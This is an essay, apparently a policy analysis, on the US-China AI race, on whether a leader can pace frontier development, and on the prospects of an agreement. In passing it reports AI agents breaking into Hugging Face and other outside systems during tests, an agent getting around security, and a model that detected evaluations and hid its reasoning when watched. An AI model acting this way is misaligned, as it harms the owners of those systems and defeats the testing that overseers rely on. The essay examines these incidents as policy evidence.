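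Governments may also be unsure whether superintelligence would be decisive. The trap works best if both countries are convinced that it would be. If each thinks there is a 20% chance, that could easily justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI but be far too little to justify a war with a nuclear power. The countries could then race for years without the follower having good reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman are right that a country certain that superintelligence would be decisive can't expect its rival to stay calm, but few governments are certain of anything like this.

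Their confidence in restraint depends partly on their claim that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That seems doubtful now, because the companies closest to the frontier sell their models to the public and use many of the same chips to do research and serve customers.

### What happens in the simulations

No country has yet faced a rival on the verge of superintelligence, so some researchers have had people role-play the situation. The best-documented exercise is Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

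Players usually form four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies. Each turn, a team divides its research effort between branches of AI and chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything from a treaty to a cyberattack. Teams commit to their choices before seeing the others', and can keep them secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, using scores for each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

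In the game, theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. Companies usually sided with their own governments and told them safety was a priority, but often neglected it internally. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach, and cheating was common. Disrupting the chip supply slowed AI progress but didn't stop it. When players split into national blocs, the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI.

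Katzke and Futerman cite that last result as evidence for their trap. But the teams in these games often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, so the results can't show that a clear lead is more dangerous than a narrow one. If anything, they suggest that players also see reasons to fight when the gap is small.

The results also depend heavily on the facilitators' judgement. Three people who helped design the game ran it, decided the outcomes of the players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how often each outcome occurred. Most participants came from circles already interested in AI risk, and all five of the conference games took place at effective altruism conferences. At least 39 games included someone with expert knowledge of AI, but a researcher playing China's president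 may not make the choices the real president would.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. In the story, the leading American company automates its own research. China concentrates its chips in one enormous site and steals the company's model, but stays behind. Although the US is ahead, its lead of a few months seems too small to be safe, so American officials make contingency plans to strike Chinese data centres first.

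Exercises like these show what the participants find plausible, not what will happen. They are most useful for finding moves that a formal model leaves out, such as a company misleading its own government. They are much less useful for estimating how likely a war would be, since players don't face the real consequences of starting a nuclear crisis.

### Is a year more provocative than a few months?

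The further behind China is, the more destructive a war it might be willing to start to avoid losing the race. As a rough illustration, suppose that China has an 80% chance of losing when it is a year behind and a 50% chance when it is three months behind, and that attacking first would halve either chance. If losing meant American domination, an attack would reduce the chance of domination by 40 percentage points in the first case and 25 in the second.

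But if Beijing thought that losing carried only a 10% chance of domination, those reductions would shrink to 4 and 2.5 points. In this example, China's beliefs about what AI can do change its incentive tenfold, while the longer lead raises it by only 60%. The numbers are invented, but beliefs about how much winning matters could plausibly vary more than the odds of winning.

The calculation also assumes that an attack works equally well whatever the size of the lead. An attack that delays the leader by four months would put a follower in front if it had been three months behind, but would leave it eight months behind if it had been a year behind. Minor sabotage is therefore more tempting in a close race, and probably more likely. To erase a one-year lead, the follower would have to do much more damage, probably with weapons that the leader could not ignore. A clear lead probably makes such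 a major attack more likely if the follower believes that AI will be decisive.

How the country behind reacts also depends on what the leader says it will do with its advantage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman point out that statements like these give China and Russia good reason to fear an American project. A one-year lead is much less alarming when the leading country seems content to sell software.

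At present, China shows few signs of believing that the next few models will decide its future. If that remained true while the American lead grew from between six and nine months to a year, Beijing would probably respond with more spending, more copying and more pressure over minerals and chips. The same lead would be much more dangerous if Chinese intelligence concluded that American AI was improving itself without much human help, because Beijing would then have a reason to act and limited time to do it.

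## Could the leader slow down alone and stay ahead?

The leading country can slow down and use the time for safety work if it accepts a smaller lead. A country twelve months ahead could stop improving its models for five months and still be seven months ahead, which is roughly the United States' current lead.

That sum assumes that the follower carries on as before. If each side's pace is a fraction of its normal speed, then

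new lead = old lead − months of slowdown × (follower's pace − leader's pace)

If the leader runs at half speed for a year, it makes six months of ordinary progress and gains six extra months to study and secure its models. The table shows how much of its lead would remain, in months of ordinary progress.

| Follower's pace during the year | Starting 12 months ahead | Starting 7 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
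| Normal | 6 months | 1 month |
| Three-quarters | 9 months | 4 months |
| Half | 12 months | 7 months |

A country with a clear lead could slow down this much and stay ahead in every row of the table. The United States, with a lead of seven months, would have only a narrow margin left if Chinese companies kept up their pace, but would keep its whole lead if they slowed down equally.

### Would China slow down too?

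In December 2026, ChinaTalk concluded that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think. The main reason is that Chinese companies would have less to copy. Both cases it considered assume that the leading American companies act together.

In the first case, the government restricts what the companies put into research, for example by limiting their compute or their use of AI to automate the work. A large cut would shorten the lead less than one might expect. The Institute for Progress estimates that the American advantage in compute gives the US a lead of about 13 months before any copying. On that estimate, each halving of American compute would shorten the lead by just over three months.

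The lead remaining after that depends on how copying works. If copying always gains China 6.5 months, the first halving would cut today's lead from 6.5 months to about three, and the second would eliminate it. If copying always recovers half of the gap, about five months would remain after the first halving and three after the second. ChinaTalk expects restrictions like these to take away a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. That seems right for a moderate cut, but a drastic one would be a gamble on how much China depends on American models.

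A freeze would shorten the lead more than a single cut would. If American companies held their compute constant while China's doubled every year, they would lose another three months of lead each year.

In the second case, the companies keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because capabilities grow just as fast, but thinks US regulation is heading this way. In its example, copying speeds China up by about six months, and American companies hold each model back for an extra six months. Chinese companies would then wait about six months longer to learn from each one, so the balance between the two countries may hardly change.

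Suppose an American company finishes a model in month 0, and a Chinese company can match it either seven months after its release by copying it, or in month 13 without any help.

| American company holds the model for | China matches it in | Months on the market without a Chinese equal | The same, if copying doesn't help China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | Month 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 months | Month 13 | 7 | 1 |
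| 9 months | Month 13 | 4 | China releases first, by 2 months |

With a six-month release delay, American customers get the model later, but it stays ahead of its Chinese competitors for as long as before. The gap between the models in the two countries' laboratories grows from seven months to 13. ChinaTalk therefore thinks that release delays would probably sustain the true gap and might even widen it. Delaying beyond six months would not slow China further, because by then Chinese companies could reach the same level unaided.

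The last column shows how much the result depends on the assumption about copying. If Chinese companies would have matched the model in month 7 anyway, a six-month delay would use up nearly the whole commercial lead.

### Secret models, new ideas and lost chips

Release delays do little to reduce dangers that arise inside a company. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model at the time. A longer delay before release would not have prevented the attack. The company could also use the model to build its successor during the delay, and many supporters of pacing fear this recursive self-improvement most.

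Chinese companies might also respond to a shortage of American models by doing more of their own research. ChinaTalk doubts that a shortage of chips makes developers more inventive, but a shortage of models to copy is slightly different, because a company that copies because copying is easier can move staff and chips to original work. Its progress would slow, but probably by less than the 13-month estimate implies, because that estimate holds the company's research effort fixed.

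Some recent evidence suggests that US restrictions on overseas compute could slow Chinese companies' releases. Lin Feng reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but was behind schedule by the end of that month. One source thought that new American restrictions on overseas data centres could delay it until early 2027 or later. Someone familiar with Moonshot's operations said that its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute.

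That supports ChinaTalk's general view that Chinese progress depends on American inputs, but it is stronger evidence of dependence on chips than of dependence on copying. In Lin Feng's article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that measures against distillation mostly affect updates to existing models, while flagship models need large training runs and therefore compute. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes in the model's design. If that is true, an American release delay would hurt Moonshot less than other companies. GLM-5.5 might also be late simply because training runs often fall behind schedule.

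Data centres take years to plan and build, so if the United States stopped building them and then found that China was catching up, it could not quickly make up the lost compute. A limit on how much compute companies use for research is easier to reverse, because the companies keep their chips, which they can use to serve customers in the meantime.

### How would pacing work?

The best-known proposal comes from Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed what misaligned agents (ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend) can do together. He worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

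1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

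The second step would use up the lead. Qian quotes Amodei as writing that pacing among democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over China. Amodei also thinks that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But if China kept its pace, the current lead of six to nine months would be too short for the United States to delay by a year and stay ahead. The United States would need a longer lead first, or Chinese companies would have to slow down as well. Amodei wants tighter chip controls and better defences against distillation, which might help with both.

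Parrack is more optimistic because he thinks the United States leads China by years in compute, even though it leads by months in research. He would cap the compute that companies use for research while they continue to deploy AI widely. The United States could, for instance, use twice as much compute for research as China does and still extend its lead. At the rate he assumes, twice the compute should make research about 1.4 times as fast, so the lead would grow by five months a year, but only if China learned nothing from American companies.

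Parrack also calculates that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for everything else as China. If four American companies each matched it separately, the ratio would be 14. Either way, the United States would have a large reserve of AI for defence and the economy, even if the two countries' models were equally good.

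Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, focus on what must be in place before development can slow. The industry must agree on what "paced" development means, which could be a limit on capabilities, compute or the share of resources going to new systems. Someone must check compliance, and the government must then support the arrangement and make it binding on companies that would prefer to ignore it. They warn that the science of verification is young and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

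AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also favours slowing down at home first, partly because slower American companies would leave China with weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This reverses the order in AI 2040, the same group's longer plan, which depends on a joint regime with China (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026). The group developed the domestic proposals in less than a week of brainstorming and offers them as a basis for discussion.

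*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends preparing now and slowing down only if necessary. The government would define thresholds at which automated research becomes seriously dangerous. A company that crossed one would face incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or wider use of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the risk of bad regulation.

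Greenblatt sorted his plans by political will, which makes them useful for comparing these proposals. Plan A depends on international cooperation, Plan B on a lead that the US government helps to create and protect, and Plan C on a leading company spending its own lead. Plan D covers a company that is unwilling to slow down much, leaving a small number of concerned employees to do what they can. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* also sorts its plans from A to D.

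| Proposal | What slows down | Who has to act | Where the time comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, step two | Growth in capabilities | Companies in democracies, with government help | The lead over China |
| Parrack | Research, but not deployment | The United States as a whole | The advantage in compute |
| Leicht and Singer | Whatever the industry standard covers | Companies first, then government | Depends on the standard |
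| AI Futures Project | The American frontier | The US government | The lead, plus a slower China |
| Fist and colleagues | The riskiest automated research | The US government, after a threshold | A lead extended by chip controls |
| Greenblatt, Plan C | One company's development | The leading company | Two to nine months over its nearest rival |

All but the last require several American companies to slow down together. In Greenblatt's terms, they are closer to Plan B than Plan C, although a lead of six to nine months is shorter than the one to three years Plan B assumes.

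### A gift to China?

President Trump rejected the idea two days after Amodei's essay appeared. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms* quotes a post in which he complained of a conspiracy against AI and data centres, wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China", and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" David Sacks, his former AI adviser, made a similar argument. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that the United States is six to nine months ahead, "so really, every month counts."

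Most safety rules would shorten the American lead by far less than a month. In 2025, Astral Codex Ten estimated that the tests in the main American safety bills would cost a large developer about $25 million, compared with $25–75 billion to train GPT-6. People at AI companies thought that staff time and delays would bring the total to about 1% of training costs, and the next round of rules might add another 1%. Together, these costs would reduce an American advantage of ten times China's compute to 9.8 times. At the rate of progress behind the 13-month estimate, that would shorten the lead by about three days.

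Pacing is different because it is supposed to delay the leader by months. Trump's objection is strongest if Chinese companies would continue at full speed, and they have not promised to slow down. According to Leicht and Singer, China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer suspect that this response reflects current tensions and could change once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

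Much of Beijing's objection was to Amodei's wish to keep restricting China's access to advanced technology, so its reaction doesn't prove that a slowdown wouldn't help China. A slowdown could leave China better off than no slowdown, but could well leave it worse off if it came with tighter chip controls.

Kumari (2026) points out in *AI slow down* that Amodei also wants democracies to stay ahead. He and Trump differ over how much of the lead the United States can safely use. Qian doubts that any lead would settle the matter. When people in Washington told her that the United States should get further ahead before slowing down, she asked how far would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

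She argues that fears about China shift from one supposed advantage to another. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, for example, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, despite worries that talented researchers are leaving for China. Without a definite threshold, "get ahead first" can justify putting off regulation forever. Anyone who wants a longer lead so that the United States can slow down later should say in advance how long the lead must be and which measurement would show that the country has reached it.

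### Is a year long enough?

A different objection is that staying ahead would not help, because a year is too short to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Nobody knows how long that would take, and in *Racing to the Precipice*, the amount of safety a lead allows depends on it.

The leader may need better safety tests as well as more time. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell when it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Researchers rely heavily on behaviour in tests and on written reasoning to judge whether a model is safe. If both become less informative, six more months of the same tests could mostly produce false confidence.

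Amodei argues that models have become worth studying. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and he compares studying those models' alignment to studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can investigate. That makes an extra year more valuable than it was in 2023, though it doesn't show that a year would be enough.

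A year could also be useful without solving the whole problem. Better security and a better understanding of why agents attack other people's computers would reduce some risks. But if alignment takes a decade, using up a one-year lead would only postpone most of the danger, and the leader would have no lead left when the next decision came. Amodei's argument about 2023 also suggests that time is more useful as models get closer to being dangerous. If so, the leader should save most of its lead until models are close to that point, which requires recognising when they are.

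### Seven weeks ahead of the nearest competitor

No American company can use up the national lead over China by slowing down alone. If the leading company in September 2026 had stopped for three months, its nearest domestic competitor, about seven weeks behind, would have passed it about halfway through. The American frontier would have slipped by seven weeks at most, so China would have had nearly as much to copy as it did without the pause.

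80,000 Hours says that every week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to win over customers, investors and researchers with a better model, so nobody wants to slow down first. An open letter from employees of the leading companies, printed in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The letter had 1,224 signatures at first and almost 1,400 by mid-September. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they did not call for an immediate one.

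The companies' safety policies now allow for this pressure. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI made a similar change in 2025, writing that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

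Anthropic's condition is essentially a rule for using a lead to pause, and it makes some sense, because pausing without a lead sets a company back a great deal and may do little for anyone's safety. But if seven weeks does not count as significant, the rule would not have required a pause from any leading American company in September 2026. The rule requires less as the race gets closer and more dangerous. OpenAI's clause has the added problem that one careless competitor can weaken everyone else's precautions.

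### What the companies did in 2026

The companies did sometimes pause work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing Astra in early September. In late September, after another agent got around its security, OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models and shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, halted external cyber evaluations. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

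These pauses show that a company under heavy pressure can accept some delay. They are weaker evidence that it would slow down as a precaution, because most followed an incident that had already embarrassed the company. The companies also decided for themselves when to resume. According to 80,000 Hours, the outside testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

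Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. That is a serious delay when seven weeks separate first place from second. He also argues from this that a steadier pace might not slow a company down overall. A company that loses two months a year to setbacks makes ten months of progress in twelve. It would make the same progress at 83% of full speed if the slower pace avoided those setbacks.

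Parrack's argument is plausible for a small slowdown, and unlike most safety arguments, it would appeal to a company's self-interest. But the evidence comes mainly from one company in one bad summer. Slower development would not prevent every incident, and a company working at half speed would have to avoid six months of setbacks a year to make up for the lost time.

### Getting every company to slow down

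Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, which is an obstacle for a company that wants its competitors to slow down with it. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes Amodei's essay as a request for a waiver that would let companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of Amodei's proposal within hours.

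Critics find this enthusiasm suspicious. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the antitrust exemption "a ruse", and The American Conservative expects the proposals to create a cartel that protects established companies from start-ups. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei made his proposal. If all companies slow down equally, the leading company keeps its lead.

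Amodei can be right about the danger and still benefit from his solution. This conflict of interest is mainly a reason not to let the companies write the rules by themselves. A law that limited every frontier developer would avoid most of the antitrust problem because competitors would not have to make a private deal. Amodei considers regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method. He recommends voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

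Leicht and Singer warn that voluntary standards would barely reduce risk if even one major developer refused to follow them. They also note that the president might use antitrust law to stop developers from coordinating, and that Congress seems unlikely to act in time.

Embedded evaluators would help ease the fear that others are cheating. They could work inside a company, as banking supervisors sometimes do in the banks they oversee, and check its training logs and internal messages against its promises. But their credibility depends partly on who chooses and pays them. The American Conservative objects that METR, Amodei's example of an evaluator, has received funding from an organisation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Competitors would find evaluators more credible if the government appointed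 them or a levy on all developers funded them.

The closest thing so far to a common set of rules is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor might eventually do part of the work Amodei wants embedded evaluators to do.

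The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Internal controls and audits don't limit how fast a company may improve its models, so a signatory could keep every promise and still race. The accord also doesn't guarantee any company that its competitors will wait if it stops to fix a problem, which is the assurance a front-runner seven weeks ahead would need most.

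## Is an agreement with China needed, and does a lead help to get one?

A country with a lead can slow down on its own, but it can use each month of that lead only once. If both countries instead worked at half speed for three years, each would gain 18 months for safety work and the gap between them would stay the same. They are very unlikely to do that without an agreement.

### What a lead can't do

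A lead doesn't change what the follower does when it catches up. Suppose American companies reach a dangerous capability in January and handle it carefully, and a less careful Chinese company reaches it in August. The lead has postponed the accident by seven months. That time is useful if people use it to build defences, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent considers an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But an agreement on safety standards could give the Chinese company a reason to be more careful, which a lead doesn't.

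The larger the US lead, the more reason China also has to worry about how the United States will use it. An agreement could limit those uses, or at least give China advance warning of them.

Both countries would benefit from sharing warnings too. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Beijing would have had to guess whether Washington had ordered the attack, and a quick, believable explanation could have prevented a crisis. Talks can also reveal how far each side has advanced. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials think safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

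Finally, an agreement could cover countries that neither Washington nor Beijing controls. Covering them matters more the longer a slowdown lasts, because they would have more time to catch up.

### The commitment problem

Two countries can both want an agreement and still fail to reach one. The political scientist James Fearon described one reason in a 1995 article on the causes of war. Applied to AI, it works like this:

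1. The leader offers the follower a fair share of AI's benefits and promises not to threaten it.
2. The follower can still hurt the leader, so the leader has a reason to keep its promise.
3. The leader's AI improves until the follower can no longer do much harm.
4. The leader can now take back most of what it offered, and no court can stop it.
5. The follower sees this coming, so it rejects the offer and resists while it still can.

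This can happen even if the leader is honest. An American president could sincerely promise restraint in 2026, but a different president would decide in 2030 whether to keep the promise.

For example, suppose AI is worth 100 a year to the two countries together for five years, and the deal splits this equally.

- If the leader keeps its promise, the follower gets 5 × 50 = 250.
- If the follower resists now, perhaps through sabotage or a crash programme, it gets 30 a year, or 150.
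- If the leader breaks its promise after a year and leaves the follower 10 a year, the follower gets 50 + 4 × 10 = 90.

The follower should sign if it thinks the chance *k* that the leader will keep its promise satisfies

250*k* + 90(1 − *k*) ≥ 150

This works out to a chance of at least 37.5%. If the leader could eventually leave the follower with nothing, the chance would have to be at least 50%. But if the leader could never push the follower below 25 a year, the follower would lose nothing by signing, even if the leader was certain to cheat.

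A deal therefore requires less trust if it stops the balance of power from shifting very far. Goldstein and Salib proposed such a deal in 2025. The United States and China would set up a joint AI lab with an American and a Chinese chief executive. The two governments would share control equally and split the tax revenue evenly. Both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time, so neither would have to rely on the other's promises about how it would behave once stronger. But the United States would have to give up its lead, and the lab would have to stay ahead of every private company.

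The leader has a similar worry, that if it slows down and lets the follower catch up, the follower might break the deal and race ahead. This worry is milder because the leader can speed up again when it notices the breach, whereas a follower that has waited too long may have no good response.

Chinese officials and advisers have the US-Soviet precedent in mind. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a conversation in which the columnist told a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

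### What the two governments have agreed

The existing arrangements between the US and China are modest and began with nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) reports that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit to start a new round of talks on AI safety. The first dialogue took place in September as part of a round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

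Later that month, Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions of the announcement, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, while China's State Council calls it AI.

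Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the US or China to use the channel, and what each would tell the other. This could matter because a company might consider a runaway agent a routine bug, or might not tell its own government for days.

The next exchange was due by November. It isn't clear whether it took place as planned, but Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

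This understanding seems to have been only oral, since VOA reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. According to Rediff (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control", which is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. Human involvement may not improve safety if, for example, an officer has only ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation.

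None of these arrangements limits how fast either country develops AI or how capable its models may become, and all of them are purely bilateral. Both governments have rejected Amodei's call to slow down, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

Trump's position has softened a little since September. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes him saying that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes". Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails", but ruled out rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He repeated that whoever wins the race wins. These remarks leave room for shared safety tests but little room for a slowdown.

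Small arrangements sometimes lead to larger ones, but the US-Soviet nuclear hotline probably did little to bring about the 1963 test ban treaty. *Il freno d'emergenza dell'Ia*, an opinion piece in the Italian newspaper il Giornale, recalls that Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline in June 1963 and, with Britain, signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere less than seven weeks later. But negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958. No similar talks on limiting AI development are under way in public.

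### Does a lead give the United States leverage?

Anthropic's position in practice resembles Aschenbrenner's hope of negotiating from strength. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report on the essay, he argues that tighter controls would preserve the American lead and so give companies room to develop their models more carefully.

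That is a good argument for having time, but it does little to explain why China would sign. If the United States keeps the controls whatever China does, they give China no reason to cooperate. The lead helps in a negotiation only if the United States is willing to trade part of it, or if China expects to fall further behind without a deal. Arms control history supports this. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when it expected to catch up, but accepted limits on missile defences in SALT I when it feared superior American technology.

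*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026, with Simon Goldstein) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should seek a mutual deal and be prepared to threaten "throttling" if China refuses. The article's subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests that the United States would refrain from throttling China's AI industry in exchange for China pacing its development.

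Chips and rented compute are the most obvious things to restrict. The threat could be serious. The Institute for Progress estimates that strict controls and an end to distillation could put the United States more than two years ahead. If China expected that, it might well prefer a deal that kept it within seven months of the United States or let it catch up gradually.

But Washington is already tightening chip controls without asking for anything in return. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. If the United States imposes restrictions whatever China does, threatening them gives China no reason to cooperate, unless Washington also makes clear what would reverse them. Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy. If so, threatening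 to cut off those sales would put little pressure on China, and less than threatening to restrict its access to overseas compute.

The leverage may not last either, because China will have less to fear from American controls as Huawei makes more chips. This is a reason to negotiate early, since waiting for a clear lead could leave Washington further ahead but with fewer ways to hurt or reward China.

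A lead also affects what the leader wants. In their 2025 article, Goldstein and Salib considered a race with "momentum", in which each step ahead is worth more than the one before. For example, AI that is 5% better than a rival's might make a country 5% more likely to win a war, while AI that is 10% better might make it 20% more likely. Another step is therefore worth much more to a country that is already ahead than to one that is level with its rival. If AI works like this, a larger lead will make the United States better able to demand a deal but less interested in one.

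Some Americans doubt that any bargain with China would hold. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, by a former State Department expert on arms control with Russia, accepts that the two presidents should discuss AI but argues that Beijing has little willingness to make and keep strong safety commitments. That may be right, but Washington has shown little willingness either. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

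### Is anything short of a halt worth having?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the world needs to stop AI development before it reaches superintelligence. Its 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The members would limit how much compute anyone may use to train a model, track AI chips to enforce that limit, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI. The draft acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

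An early halt might be easier to agree on than a late slowdown under pacing, when both sides could see what the leader was about to gain. Salib objects that China won't accept permanent second place, and a halt would freeze China about seven months behind. But that gap matters much less if neither country is allowed to approach a decisive capability. China can live with somewhat weaker coding models.

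Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is a strong objection to an American halt that doesn't bind China, such as the ban on superintelligence that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." The objection is much weaker against a verified halt in both countries, because China would have stopped too. Amodei's better arguments against a verified halt are that it may be impossible to arrange and that it would delay AI's benefits.

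Rendall and colleagues also warn that a race could end in a loss of control, and they recommend a mix of unilateral and cooperative safety efforts. They are sometimes grouped with supporters of a halt, but they don't claim that only a verified halt would be safe.

More limited agreements could still help. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that the September dialogue define urgent safety concerns and find ways to share research. Sharing a method for stopping AI agents from escaping would make both countries safer even if neither slowed down, though it wouldn't help if capabilities improved too fast for any method to keep up.

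### Could the United States manage without one?

There are two very different arguments that America doesn't need a deal. Bessent argues that the United States is ahead and must stay there. He treats Chinese AI as the danger and American AI as the defence. His argument doesn't address accidents at American companies, which were responsible for some of the most alarming incidents of 2026.

The other argument comes from people who do want to slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States could regulate on its own "without necessarily needing an agreement with China", because Chinese companies would have less to copy and might slow down too. That seems reasonable for a few months of extra testing, but less convincing for a slowdown of several years, because China could use the time to build its own chips and do more of its own research.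 Even if unilateral regulation preserved the whole lead, the less careful Chinese company in the January example would still eventually reach the same capabilities.

Modest caution therefore does not require an agreement while the lead lasts. An agreement becomes much more important if safety work would take longer than the lead, or if one careless developer anywhere could cause a disaster.

### How could each side check the other?

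Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Such a pact would require each side to have good evidence that the other is holding back.

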